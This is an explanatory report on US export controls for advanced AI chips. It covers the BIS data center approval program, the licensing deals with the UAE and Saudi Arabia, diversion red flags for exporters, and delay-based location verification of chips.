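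The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations, still contained the security list when checked on August 26, 2026. During that time, an operator seeking validated status for a data center would have found only the procedure for a framework that BIS no longer supported.

BIS tried to replace it. On February 26, 2026, it sent the White House budget office a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", then withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had earlier said it intended to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and issue a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology securely abroad. The November 2026 rule rescinded those parts, but its summary describes no new program for approving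 data centers in advance.

### Whether the October 2024 program survives

The October 2024 program probably survives as a single program, without the later division into universal and national status. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinds the worldwide license requirement and "other regulatory changes implemented by the AI Diffusion rule". The AI Diffusion rule introduced that division, but BIS had created the program itself three months earlier in a separate rule.

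However, the AI Diffusion Rule rewrote the section that contained the program, so BIS would have had to restore the earlier wording as well as delete the new. The summary of the November rule doesn't mention validated end users. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and names two parts that it kept, neither of which concerns data center approvals. This report is consistent with a return to the October 2024 text but doesn't establish it. Before spending money on an application, an operator should read the current section 748.15 and Supplement No. 8 and ask BIS whether it is accepting applications.

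If the program is back, it is more useful than it was in 2024. It applies wherever covered chips need a license, except in D:5 countries, so the November rule would have implicitly extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The company in Johor could not have applied in October 2024, because Malaysia had no such license requirement. Now it could, if Malaysia's government gave the necessary assurances. Giving them may be difficult while the authorities there are still trying to find out who is importing advanced chips.

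The program would also be stricter in one respect, because a validated data center may not use its chips for any activity described in part 744 of the EAR, and part 744 now includes the limit on remote access. An approved operator that rented 800 H200s to a Chinese company would risk losing its validated status as well as violating section 744.24.

There is little sign that anyone ever obtained data center validated end user status. BIS publishes the names of validated end users, but the list it printed when it opened the data center program contained only approvals under the older program. No later approval of a data center seems to be public. BIS had little time to approve anyone before the AI Diffusion Rule, and companies had little reason to apply after the government promised to abandon that rule. Because an approval begins with a private letter, the absence of a published name is strong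 evidence, but not proof, that no data center was approved.

### Which demands are now license conditions

The customer checks have carried over into later rules more than the other requirements. BIS's January 2026 rule for China, published in the Federal Register, requires them along with a description of physical security and limits on transferring model weights. In 2024 BIS also suggested a computing-power threshold as a possible condition for approved data centers. Under the November 2026 rule, section 744.24 now applies such a threshold to data centers abroad in general.

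BIS has not carried over every earlier requirement, and neither rule publicly requires an ordinary buyer to meet FedRAMP High, remove Chinese equipment or report its inventory every six months. BIS can still add any of these requirements to an individual license, and it rarely publishes license conditions. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule also removed the classification for model weights, so the weights no longer have their own control.

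A company applying for a license for a data center in Malaysia would benefit from using the October 2024 list as a guide to what officials may ask. It might leave out a full list of its fans and cables, but it would help to include a customer list, a chip inventory and the results of an outside security test, because officials are likely to ask about these subjects even without the list.

### Could these measures stop a government?

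Probably not, if a capable government made the theft a priority. The most detailed public research on this is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unknown software flaws to bribing employees, and defined five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop. The upper three are the most relevant here:

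| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | 10 experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND concluded that companies could not yet reach level 5 and would need further research and government help. It recommended measures well beyond those required for a normal security certificate, including keeping model weights on a very small number of closely watched systems, reducing the number of people who can access the weights, and eventually using isolated networks with physical limits on outgoing data.

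FedRAMP High is a demanding standard, but the government designed it for unclassified information. It would stop many criminals and make hacking by a state harder and easier to detect, but it cannot be relied on to keep a state out. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into the company's email service and read messages belonging to Gina Raimondo, who as Commerce Secretary was responsible for the chip controls. Microsoft had far more money and expertise for security than most of the companies that might have applied for national status.

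The standards could still have been useful, because many of the data centers would hold nothing worth a billion-dollar operation. The company in Johor rents computing power to local banks. A Chinese agency would gain little by stealing a bank's fraud-detection model, and it could get the chips more easily in other ways. If an American developer stored its best unpublished model in the same building, FedRAMP High would be too weak. A single baseline is likely to be excessive for the banks and inadequate for the developer. The October 2024 program handled this better, at least in principle, because BIS could tailor the conditions to each site.

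Such standards are also designed for operators who want to keep attackers out. But chip diversion often involves a dishonest buyer who controls the cameras, entry logs and customer files, so more cybersecurity would not help much. Serial numbers from the manufacturer, visits by US officials and a host government willing to prosecute might help more, because the operator can't easily fake them.

### What the security costs, and who can afford it

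Operators' objection to the cost is strongest for small data centers, because much of the expense doesn't depend on the number of chips. A site needs guards, an outside audit and a team to watch the network whether it has 500 chips or 50,000.

Suppose, for illustration, that the required measures cost $15 million to set up and $5 million a year to run, or $40 million over five years. A buyer of 50,000 H200s at $25,000 each would spend $1.25 billion on chips, and security would add 3.2% to that. The 512 chips in the Johor company's 64 servers would cost $12.8 million, and the same security measures would cost about three times as much. Even if the measures cost only $4 million, they would add almost a third to the small company's chip bill.

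Big American cloud companies have another advantage because they already meet similar standards for US government customers at home. They can reuse their procedures and staff abroad, though each foreign site would still need its own work. Strict security requirements can therefore push customers toward the largest providers. This isn't necessarily bad for security, since US officials can watch a few large companies more easily than hundreds of small ones. But it would be awkward for a government that wants its partners to feel they have a fair chance to build their own AI industries.

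Some of the requirements would cost an operator more in lost business than in equipment. A bank may not want its cloud provider to report its name and usage to a foreign government twice a year, and a defense ministry almost certainly won't. BIS allowed applicants to withhold customer names if a law prohibited disclosure, but not merely because a customer wanted privacy. Replacing Chinese equipment would be expensive for an existing data center and much cheaper for one still being planned.

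An operator has to weigh all this against the cost of waiting for licenses. If a $1.25 billion cluster has a useful life of five years, each month it sits idle wastes about $21 million of its value. A large operator would recover the whole $40 million in the example by avoiding two months of delay. The same delay would cost the owner of 512 chips about $430,000, so an individual license is the better choice for that company even if the wait is long.

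## Approvals negotiated between governments

Stargate UAE, an AI chip cluster planned for Abu Dhabi, will draw one gigawatt of electricity when it is complete. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, expects to run about 27,000 chips on 84 megawatts, or 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Stargate UAE would hold about 320,000 chips, and the five-gigawatt campus around it would hold about 1.6 million.

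For orders of this size, the United States has negotiated with the host governments first and granted export permission afterward, although BIS could instead treat them as a long series of individual applications.

### Why the governments get involved

A data center company can promise to guard its chips and screen its customers, but only its government can promise to prosecute smugglers, admit American inspectors and not interfere with the data center in a crisis. In the Gulf, companies are also hard to separate from the state. Abu Dhabi backs G42, the company developing Stargate UAE, and the Saudi Public Investment Fund owns Humain. The US government also wants things that don't fit into an export license, such as foreign investment in American data centers.

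Firms can ship chips under an agreement between governments only after BIS implements it through a license or a change in the regulations. BIS has done both for G42. A server maker that shipped chips on the basis of a presidential announcement alone would be breaking the law.

A change in the regulations is public and lets any supplier ship without applying for a license, whereas a license covers a fixed quantity and its conditions are usually secret. But under a regulatory change, the buyer must meet only the conditions BIS wrote into it.

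### The May 2025 agreements

In late 2023, expanded chip controls effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations. American officials worried that the two countries' close ties to Chinese technology firms would let the chips reach China. The controls delayed flagship projects, and Chinese companies responded by offering AI platforms with few or no limits on their use.

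President Trump reversed this policy on a tour of the Gulf in May 2025. The UAE announced the five-gigawatt campus during the visit (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). The administration also announced sales of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to the two countries, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump’s Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*.

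Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that G42 stood to receive far more computing power than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed. Stargate UAE is due to use Nvidia's GB300, which has a TPP of about 60,000 based on Nvidia's published speed for 4-bit arithmetic. If it holds 320,000 of these chips, their combined TPP would be about 19.2 billion. The rule would have let a company with national status install about 5.1 billion TPP in the UAE by 2027.

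In return, the UAE deal provides for matching investment in American infrastructure, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Partners with Gulf States on AI Infrastructure, Reversing Export Restrictions*. G42 chief executive Peng Xiao (2025) promised, "What we build in the UAE, we will match in the U.S." That could mean matching dollars, megawatts or chips. New investment is also hard to distinguish from investment the UAE would have made anyway, since the country already has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States, according to BIS.

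### The licenses for Microsoft, G42 and Humain

Microsoft was shipping chips to the UAE before the agreements. Under licenses from the previous administration, it built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there, as a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip with a TPP of 4,992. In September 2025 the Commerce Department licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, as GB300s. That is probably 5,000 to 8,000 GB300s, depending on whether Microsoft converts by TPP or by speed on 16-bit numbers. The company puts its investment in the UAE at $15.2 billion, but that spending does not contribute to the promised investment in the United States.

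The bigger approvals came on November 19, 2025, the day Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince at an investment forum. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Converting all the approvals by TPP gives a rough comparison:

| Buyer | Amount approved | Approximate equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
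| Microsoft, before 2025 | 21,500 A100s | 6,800 |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | 60,400 A100s | 19,000 |
| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 |
| Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 |

The last two figures overstate the GB300's overall advantage, because it is exceptionally fast on 4-bit numbers and has a smaller lead on other work. The figures could instead be too low if the department was counting boards, since Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a board that carries two of these chips. However, the department's reference to "chips" suggests that it was counting them singly.

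Even so, the approvals covered only a small part of the companies' plans. Earlier that day Humain had said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and the department authorized about 6% of that number. On the same visit, Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain that would need about 160,000 chips at 3.1 kilowatts each. G42's 35,000 chips would fill roughly a tenth of Stargate UAE. Both companies would therefore need further permission, so the US government could see how they behaved with the first batch before approving more.

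### The July 2026 exemption for the UAE

In a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, BIS exempted the UAE government and a short list of companies from the license requirement for covered chips.

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the details. BIS moved the UAE out of Country Group D:4 and into A:5, which would normally have ended the requirement for the whole country. It kept the requirement for the UAE specifically and then exempted:

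- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and Core42, a cloud company in the same group
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

The company receiving the chips and every end user must be on the list. If a private hospital in Dubai wants two H200 servers of its own, the seller needs a license, but Core42 can receive the same servers without one. An American cloud company that isn't among the eight also has to get a license or ask BIS to add it.

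The exemption does not override the restrictions on particular uses and users, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains. Those restrictions now include section 744.24. A supplier that knows G42 will use a shipment to rent 800 H200s to a Chinese company needs a license, even though G42 is on the list.

Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* warns exporters that G42 and Core42 may receive only advanced computing items. The government agencies and the eight American companies may also use a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers many other sensitive goods. Microsoft, unlike G42, could use it to bring in thermal cameras to guard a data center.

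A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which can review ordinary license applications, have no formal role in this procedure, even though a place on the list is worth much more than a license because it has no maximum quantity.

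Suppliers still need licenses for chip transactions involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, but BIS intends to review those applications favorably. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family to make a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the export rule.

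### G42 has until April 2027

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. BIS explains in the preamble that by then they must either become "U.S. companies," a term it does not define, or apply to stay on the list. BIS might expect a change of ownership, or it might accept a move of headquarters to Delaware, which would mean treating a company backed by a foreign government as American.

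The regulation is stricter than the preamble. Under a note to the list, the exemption ends automatically on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, regardless of the companies' status by then. A supplier with deliveries planned for that spring should get an answer from BIS before committing to them.

In November 2026 BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, which it had relied on in July to keep control over the most powerful chips going to the UAE. BIS presumably included the UAE in the replacement requirement, since otherwise any Emirati company could now buy H200s without a license while a Malaysian one could not. Exporters would need to check the current section 742.6 to be sure.

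Saudi Arabia has no similar exemption, so Humain's suppliers still need licenses.

### What has been delivered

Far less is public about deliveries than about approvals. Microsoft had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE by late 2025. In Saudi Arabia, AMD's MI355X chips were serving Humain's customers by the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The November 2025 approval was for the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s, so AMD's chips may have counted toward that total.

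Humain's October 2026 plan would add 27,000 Nvidia chips and 84 megawatts of computing capacity. Installation was to begin that quarter, with large deployments from mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an American customer Humain has not named. The 27,000 chips are less than 5% of the 600,000 that Humain spoke of a year earlier.

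There seems to be no public count of the chips G42 has received. In late October, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). At Humain's rate of chips per megawatt, 200 megawatts would run about 64,000 chips, nearly twice the number authorized for G42 in November 2025. G42 might be getting the rest under the July exemption, or the first phase might open partly empty.

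Some of the delay arose on the US side. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that chip exports to the Gulf had stalled inside the administration before the July rule. Even with a presidential agreement in place, companies evidently still had the usual trouble getting a decision from the Commerce Department.

### What the companies promised, and who can check

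The Commerce Department made the November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it hasn't published them. The companies' descriptions are hardly more specific. Microsoft says its earlier licenses included strong cybersecurity and national security conditions, and that its September 2025 licenses included "updated and stringent technology safeguards".

G42 calls its system the Regulated Technology Environment and describes it as a technology and compliance framework, approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, that will govern all the company's deployments of the chips. Judging by the name, G42 would have to keep the American chips apart from its other equipment, screen the customers who use them and record who logs in. These are sensible measures, and BIS asked for much the same in its October 2024 program for data centers.

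Outsiders can check very little of this. They can read BIS's list of exempt companies, and satellite pictures show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not whether the racks inside are full or who is using them. Only the companies and officials with access to the sites and records can compare serial numbers, read the customer files or confirm that G42 turned somebody away. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, which is better than relying on visits from Washington, but one office has much else to monitor in a major trading hub.

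The July exemption may also have weakened the conditions. License conditions apply to chips shipped under the license, and BIS's list contains no security or reporting requirements for chips that G42 receives without a license. G42 may have accepted such requirements elsewhere, for example in the agreement between the governments. If it didn't, the 35,000 chips approved in 2025 are subject to stricter terms than the next 100,000.

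This matters particularly for G42. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) refers to the firm's alleged history of technology transfers to China, and notes that BIS granted the exemption while its own chief was describing enforcement as understaffed. The allegation does not show that G42 would divert chips now, but it is a reason to want evidence other than a press release.

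### The American AI Exports Program

Most countries can't negotiate a deal for a five-gigawatt campus with the White House, so the administration has set up a more standardized route for them, the American AI Exports Program. The International Trade Administration (2025), the Commerce Department's export promotion agency, runs the program under Executive Order 14320. Consortia of companies propose a complete package of American AI technology, from chips and data centers to finished applications, and the department may designate the package for government support.

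Each consortium must name one lead company, or "anchor member", and may include foreign companies within limits, according to DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026). The first round of proposals ran from April 1 to June 30, 2026. It was for "pre-set" consortia, which are standing teams that don't need a foreign buyer in mind, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI technology export proposals being accepted*. Companies can also form an "on-demand" consortium.

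The American AI Exports Program offers a designated consortium priority processing of its license applications at BIS, help from American diplomats and priority access to federal financing. The International Trade Administration is more cautious, saying in a statement that support "may include" expedited licensing review.

A designated consortium still needs an export license. Designation could hardly serve as a license for a pre-set consortium, because a license has to name the buyer. When the consortium later finds a customer in Jakarta, for example, it has to apply for a license, and BIS can refuse.

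Faster processing could still be valuable, since a buyer choosing between an American offer and a Chinese one may not want to wait six months for BIS to decide. But unless BIS hires more licensing officers, it can speed up the consortia's applications only by making other exporters wait longer, probably including small companies that couldn't assemble a consortium.

### The worldwide permit plan of early 2026

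For a few weeks in early 2026, it seemed that approval negotiated between governments might become normal for every large project. Commerce Department officials had drafted a rule that would have required US permission for virtually all AI chip exports, regardless of destination, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026).

The conditions depended on the size of the order. No single report covers all of them, and the following table combines accounts from Fudan University, 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* and EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, which carried a Reuters story:

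| Size of the order | Reported conditions |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 GB300s | Light treatment, perhaps an exemption |
| Medium-sized | Clearance before applying for a license, disclosure of how the buyer uses its equipment, and on-site inspections by US officials |
| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| 200,000 or more for one organization in one country | Investment in American data centers or security guarantees, probably after direct negotiation |

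The reports don't make clear where the medium category ended or what would have applied between 100,000 and 200,000 chips.

The draft was generous to small buyers. A thousand GB300s have a TPP of about 60,000,000, more than twice what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer receive each year without a license. The company in Johor, with 512 H200s, would have been far below the first limit. G42's 35,000 chips would have required assurances from the UAE, and Humain's 600,000 would have put Saudi Arabia in the top category. The draft would in effect have turned the terms of the Gulf deals into published requirements that increased with the number of chips.

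It would also have applied to allies. A German company that wanted 100,000 chips for a data center near Frankfurt would have needed the German government to give assurances to the US government. Under the present rules, the company ordinarily needs no license.

The department withdrew the draft on March 13, 2026, without a detailed explanation. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that an official called the earlier discussions preliminary. The US government still has not published a scale of what it expects from a country that wants 200,000 chips.

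### Influence and market share

Supporters of the deals argue that the Gulf states will build data centers anyway, and that the United States is better off if they use American chips. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the November 2025 approvals as a precedent for what it calls "compute diplomacy". The sales also bring American companies revenue, a point Freifeld (2026) makes about the July rule in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

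Experience after 2023 partly supports this argument, since Chinese companies moved in when American chips were hard to get. But those companies offered AI platforms, and China probably could not have supplied hundreds of thousands of chips comparable to the GB300 when its own companies were short of computing power. The Gulf states had a real alternative for software but a much poorer one for a gigawatt cluster, which suggests that American negotiators could have asked for a lot in return.

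Leber and colleagues mainly ask what the United States got for relaxing its controls, and they find the answer unclear. Keeping the terms of these deals secret is only partly justified. Publishing the layout of a data center's defenses would help an attacker, but publishing the number of chips delivered, the reporting schedule or the meaning of "match" would not. BIS has published the nine certifications required of anyone who wants to sell H200s to China, but the public knows less about the terms on which G42 gets much faster chips.

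The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, as one reason for the July rule. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents the chip access as a reward for that help. Helping in a war is good evidence that a government is friendly, but weak evidence that a company in Abu Dhabi checks who rents its servers. A reward is also awkward to withdraw, because if an inspector found 500 chips missing, American officials would have to weigh that loss against a military partnership.

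### Dependence on the host

A large cluster abroad depends on the host country for electricity, permits and protection. Even if an American company owned every chip in Abu Dhabi, it couldn't run them if the local government cut the power. Abu Dhabi is also just across the Gulf from Iran. The US government has leverage too, because the host needs replacement chips every few years, and the April 2027 deadline gives BIS a good opportunity to use it. But the US can't easily recover chips that are already installed.

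*Silicon Sandstorms*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that Gulf governments could use the technology for surveillance, repression or military purposes. The July exemption does little to address these risks. It lets the UAE's armed forces receive covered chips without a license, so BIS has accepted at least the risk of military use by that government.

American customers will use much of the computing power built abroad, including about 60% of Humain's latest expansion, so the complaint that it is leaving the United States needs some qualification. Companies such as Microsoft may find it quicker to build where land and electricity are available than to wait for a grid connection at home. Chips are scarce, though, and any sent to Abu Dhabi can't be used in the United States. BIS says the UAE's access will not compromise the construction of American data centers, but the July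 rule, unlike the January 2026 rule for China, doesn't require exporters to certify that American orders won't be delayed.

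## Keeping a permit after delivery

After the chips arrive, the exporter still has to keep records, tell BIS about important changes, and stop dealing in chips that it knows someone has diverted. The buyer may need a separate license to sell or move the chips later.

### Records, changes and resale

The EAR require companies to keep their export records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export itself and any later reexport or diversion the company knows about. If a seller ships servers to Johor in 2027 and learns that the buyer sent them to Jakarta in 2030, the seller must keep its records until 2035. Useful records include the serial numbers, the customer's signed statements, and notes on how the seller resolved any doubts.

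A company's statements to BIS also stay in effect, so it must notify BIS immediately if it learns that an important fact in its application has changed or may change. Suppose the cloud company in Johor got its 64 servers by saying it would rent them to local banks, and a year later it starts negotiating with an AI company in Beijing. Its 512 H200s are together below the threshold for remote access, but the application no longer describes the real use. The company should tell the license holder, and the license holder should tell BIS, before anyone signs a contract.

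The rules on resale and relocation depend on who will have the servers and where:

| What the Johor company wants to do | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Sell ten servers to another Malaysian-owned company | A license for the transfer |
| Move them to its own site in Indonesia | A license for the reexport |
| Move them to its own site in Germany | Ordinarily no new license, but the first license may forbid the move |
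| Move them to another of its buildings in Johor | Usually nothing, unless the license names the site |

A replacement for a broken chip is a new export, so the supplier needs to confirm that the license or an exception covers it.

Some companies must also file regular reports. A license can require them, and sellers must file them if they rely on the exclusion for American buyers in the five added countries. The exemption for recommender systems also has reporting and due diligence conditions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

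The EAR set no general schedule for rechecking customers. A sensible seller would recheck a customer before each new order, when the customer's ownership changes, and whenever BIS changes its lists or the related rules. The affiliates rule, for example, is due to return in January 2027.

### The warning signs BIS published in May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 "red flags" in a customer or an order. They amount to the following:

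- The customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or has bought far more since then.
- The delivery address is a home, a virtual office, a freight company or some other business with no use for so many chips.
- The address is the same as, or close to, that of a company on a US restricted list.
- Nobody can say where the chips will be installed.
- The company has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the version in another language.
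- The seller can't establish where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- The buyer is in a country where the chips need a license.
- The data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run them.
- A cloud company can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

Some of these signs are much more informative than others. The first applies to nearly every AI cloud company founded in the last four years, so it is a reason to check for the others but not to refuse a sale. A data center without enough electricity is much more telling, because an honest buyer has no use for chips it can't power. An H200 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so the 64 servers for Johor need about 640 kilowatts before cooling. A seller could ask to see the electricity contract.

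BIS also recommends seven steps for new customers. The seller should check when the customer was incorporated, who owns it, and whether the order suits its business. The seller should also warn the customer about the export rules and get a signed statement of the end use. The data center should confirm in writing that it can run the servers and that the end user may operate there, and BIS considers it good practice to verify this with a visit or an independent auditor. BIS wants extra scrutiny of data centers that can run 10 megawatts or more of these servers.

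The 10-megawatt figure is now too high to help much with remote access. Ten megawatts would run about 1,000 H200 servers, or 8,000 chips. The license requirement for remote access begins at 758 H200s, which draw less than 1 megawatt. A seller that closely questioned only the 10-megawatt sites would miss many of the data centers that the November 2026 rule covers.

### What to do when one appears

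When a red flag appears, the seller can still go ahead with the sale, but only after asking questions and getting a credible answer. If the answer isn't good enough, the seller should refuse the order or take the matter to BIS.

The guidance is not a regulation, so skipping one of the seven steps does not automatically break the law. But many license requirements depend on what the seller knows. BIS says exporters may not "self-blind", and under the EAR, officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to look.

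In Johor, the seller might find that its customer was incorporated in 2024 and had never bought chips before. The customer could show its contracts with the banks, the official record of its shareholders and its electricity contract. That would probably resolve the concern, and the seller would file the evidence. But if one of the shareholders were a company in another country whose owners nobody would name, the seller should not ship.

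Warning signs can also appear after delivery. For example, someone in Shenzhen might ask for a warranty repair on a chip that the manufacturer's records place in Johor. There may be an innocent explanation, but the manufacturer needs to hear it before it repairs the chip or sends the Johor company anything else. The EAR forbid companies to service, sell or otherwise deal with an item if they know that someone has exported it illegally.

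BIS asks sellers to have customers agree to follow the EAR and pass the same requirements on to whoever buys the chips next. Such a clause may help honest resellers understand the rules, but dishonest ones will sign it without intending to comply.

### What an inspector can find out

BIS does end-use checks, sending officials to confirm that goods are where the exporter said they would be. In 2024 it had only about a dozen specialists abroad, called export control officers. The number may have grown since, because most of its budget increase for 2026 was for enforcement. Besides chips, the officers cover every other kind of controlled product, often in several countries each.

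An on-site check in China needs the Chinese government's cooperation. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which restricts what others may ship to it without a license. If the check is still blocked after another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. This threat works best against companies that still want American goods.

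At the site, an inspector can compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records. It isn't necessary to read all of them. If 5% of a company's 10,000 chips are missing, a random sample of 60 serial numbers has a 95% chance of including at least one that the company can't produce:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If only 1% are missing, the same sample has a 45% chance of detecting it. The inspector has to choose the sample, though, and the company shouldn't know about the visit long beforehand. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes this point about a bill that would allow "periodic" audits, which don't have to be on random dates. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound.

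Even a perfect inventory shows only that the chips were there that day. It doesn't show who owns the company or who was using the chips over the internet, and the access logs may list a broker instead of the broker's customer.

Officials therefore depend heavily on suppliers, which know what they shipped and who asks for repairs and software support. BIS can demand their records of this, and did so in the Megaspeed investigation.

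### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification would let officials check on a chip between visits. The leading method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains that advanced AI chips contain unique cryptographic identifiers, which let a chip prove that it is the one answering. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond in empty space and about 200 in ordinary optical fiber. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 150 kilometers of distance, or about 100 if the signal travels through fiber:

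maximum distance = (speed of the signal × round-trip time) ÷ 2

| Round-trip time | Farthest the chip can be, through fiber | Absolute limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km |
| 13 milliseconds | 1,300 km | 1,950 km |
| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | 6,000 km |

A chip in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, might respond to a landmark in Singapore in 2 milliseconds, which puts it within 300 kilometers of the landmark. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so any response within 13 milliseconds shows that the chip is not on Hainan or the Chinese mainland.

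A slow answer shows much less about where the chip is, because cables rarely run straight and every router adds delay. An answer that takes 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Guangzhou or from one in Johor on a congested network. The method is therefore good at confirming that a chip is near where it should be but poor at proving that it is somewhere else. A slow or missing answer is reason enough to send an inspector, but not to charge anyone.

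AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS is a poor alternative because its signals are too easy to fake and often don't get through data center walls.

### How accurate it is

Several landmarks can narrow down the chip's location, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Turning delays into a point on a map is still hard, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). One remedy is to calculate the most likely area using past measurements from each landmark. Internet providers' information about their networks can serve as a further check.

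*BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a system of this kind, located internet addresses to within 100 kilometers over a large part of the area tested. The tests did not include AI chips in data centers, where the system may be more or less accurate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible within two to four years but of "relatively low precision".

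Even with an error of 100 kilometers, timing can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. It is much less reliable near the Chinese border, and it can't distinguish between two buildings in Shenzhen. If BIS licensed H200s for a carmaker there, timing could not show that they had gone to a different company across town. It also can't identify remote users.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone who physically holds a chip might be able to extract its secret key, and an answer would then no longer prove which chip sent it. They propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. It is an open question whether this would work on hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips as they age.

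Despite these limits, the results are useful if officials use them to decide where to look. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by IAPS, a think tank that helped develop the idea, suggests using the data to focus investigations and find missing chips. For example, a list of the 20 sites whose chips have stopped responding would be very useful to a team of a dozen officers.

### What chipmakers have built, and the bill in Congress

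In late 2025 Nvidia described optional software that lets data center operators monitor their own chips, including their location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that delay-based location checks will first appear on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An optional feature helps an operator that wants to reassure BIS, but the companies that worry BIS most are unlikely to turn it on. The many older chips already abroad will need inspections unless a software update can add the feature.

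The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill, as Rehman quotes it, would give the Commerce Secretary one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported to or transferred within a foreign country. Location checks could qualify, but so could inspections or statements from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If Commerce accepted statements alone, the act would add little to what sellers already collect.

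The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Foster and the association could both be right if "infeasible" refers more to the rules and deadlines than to the engineering. Still, if Nvidia is already putting the tracking feature on its chips, it is hard to argue that the technology doesn't work.

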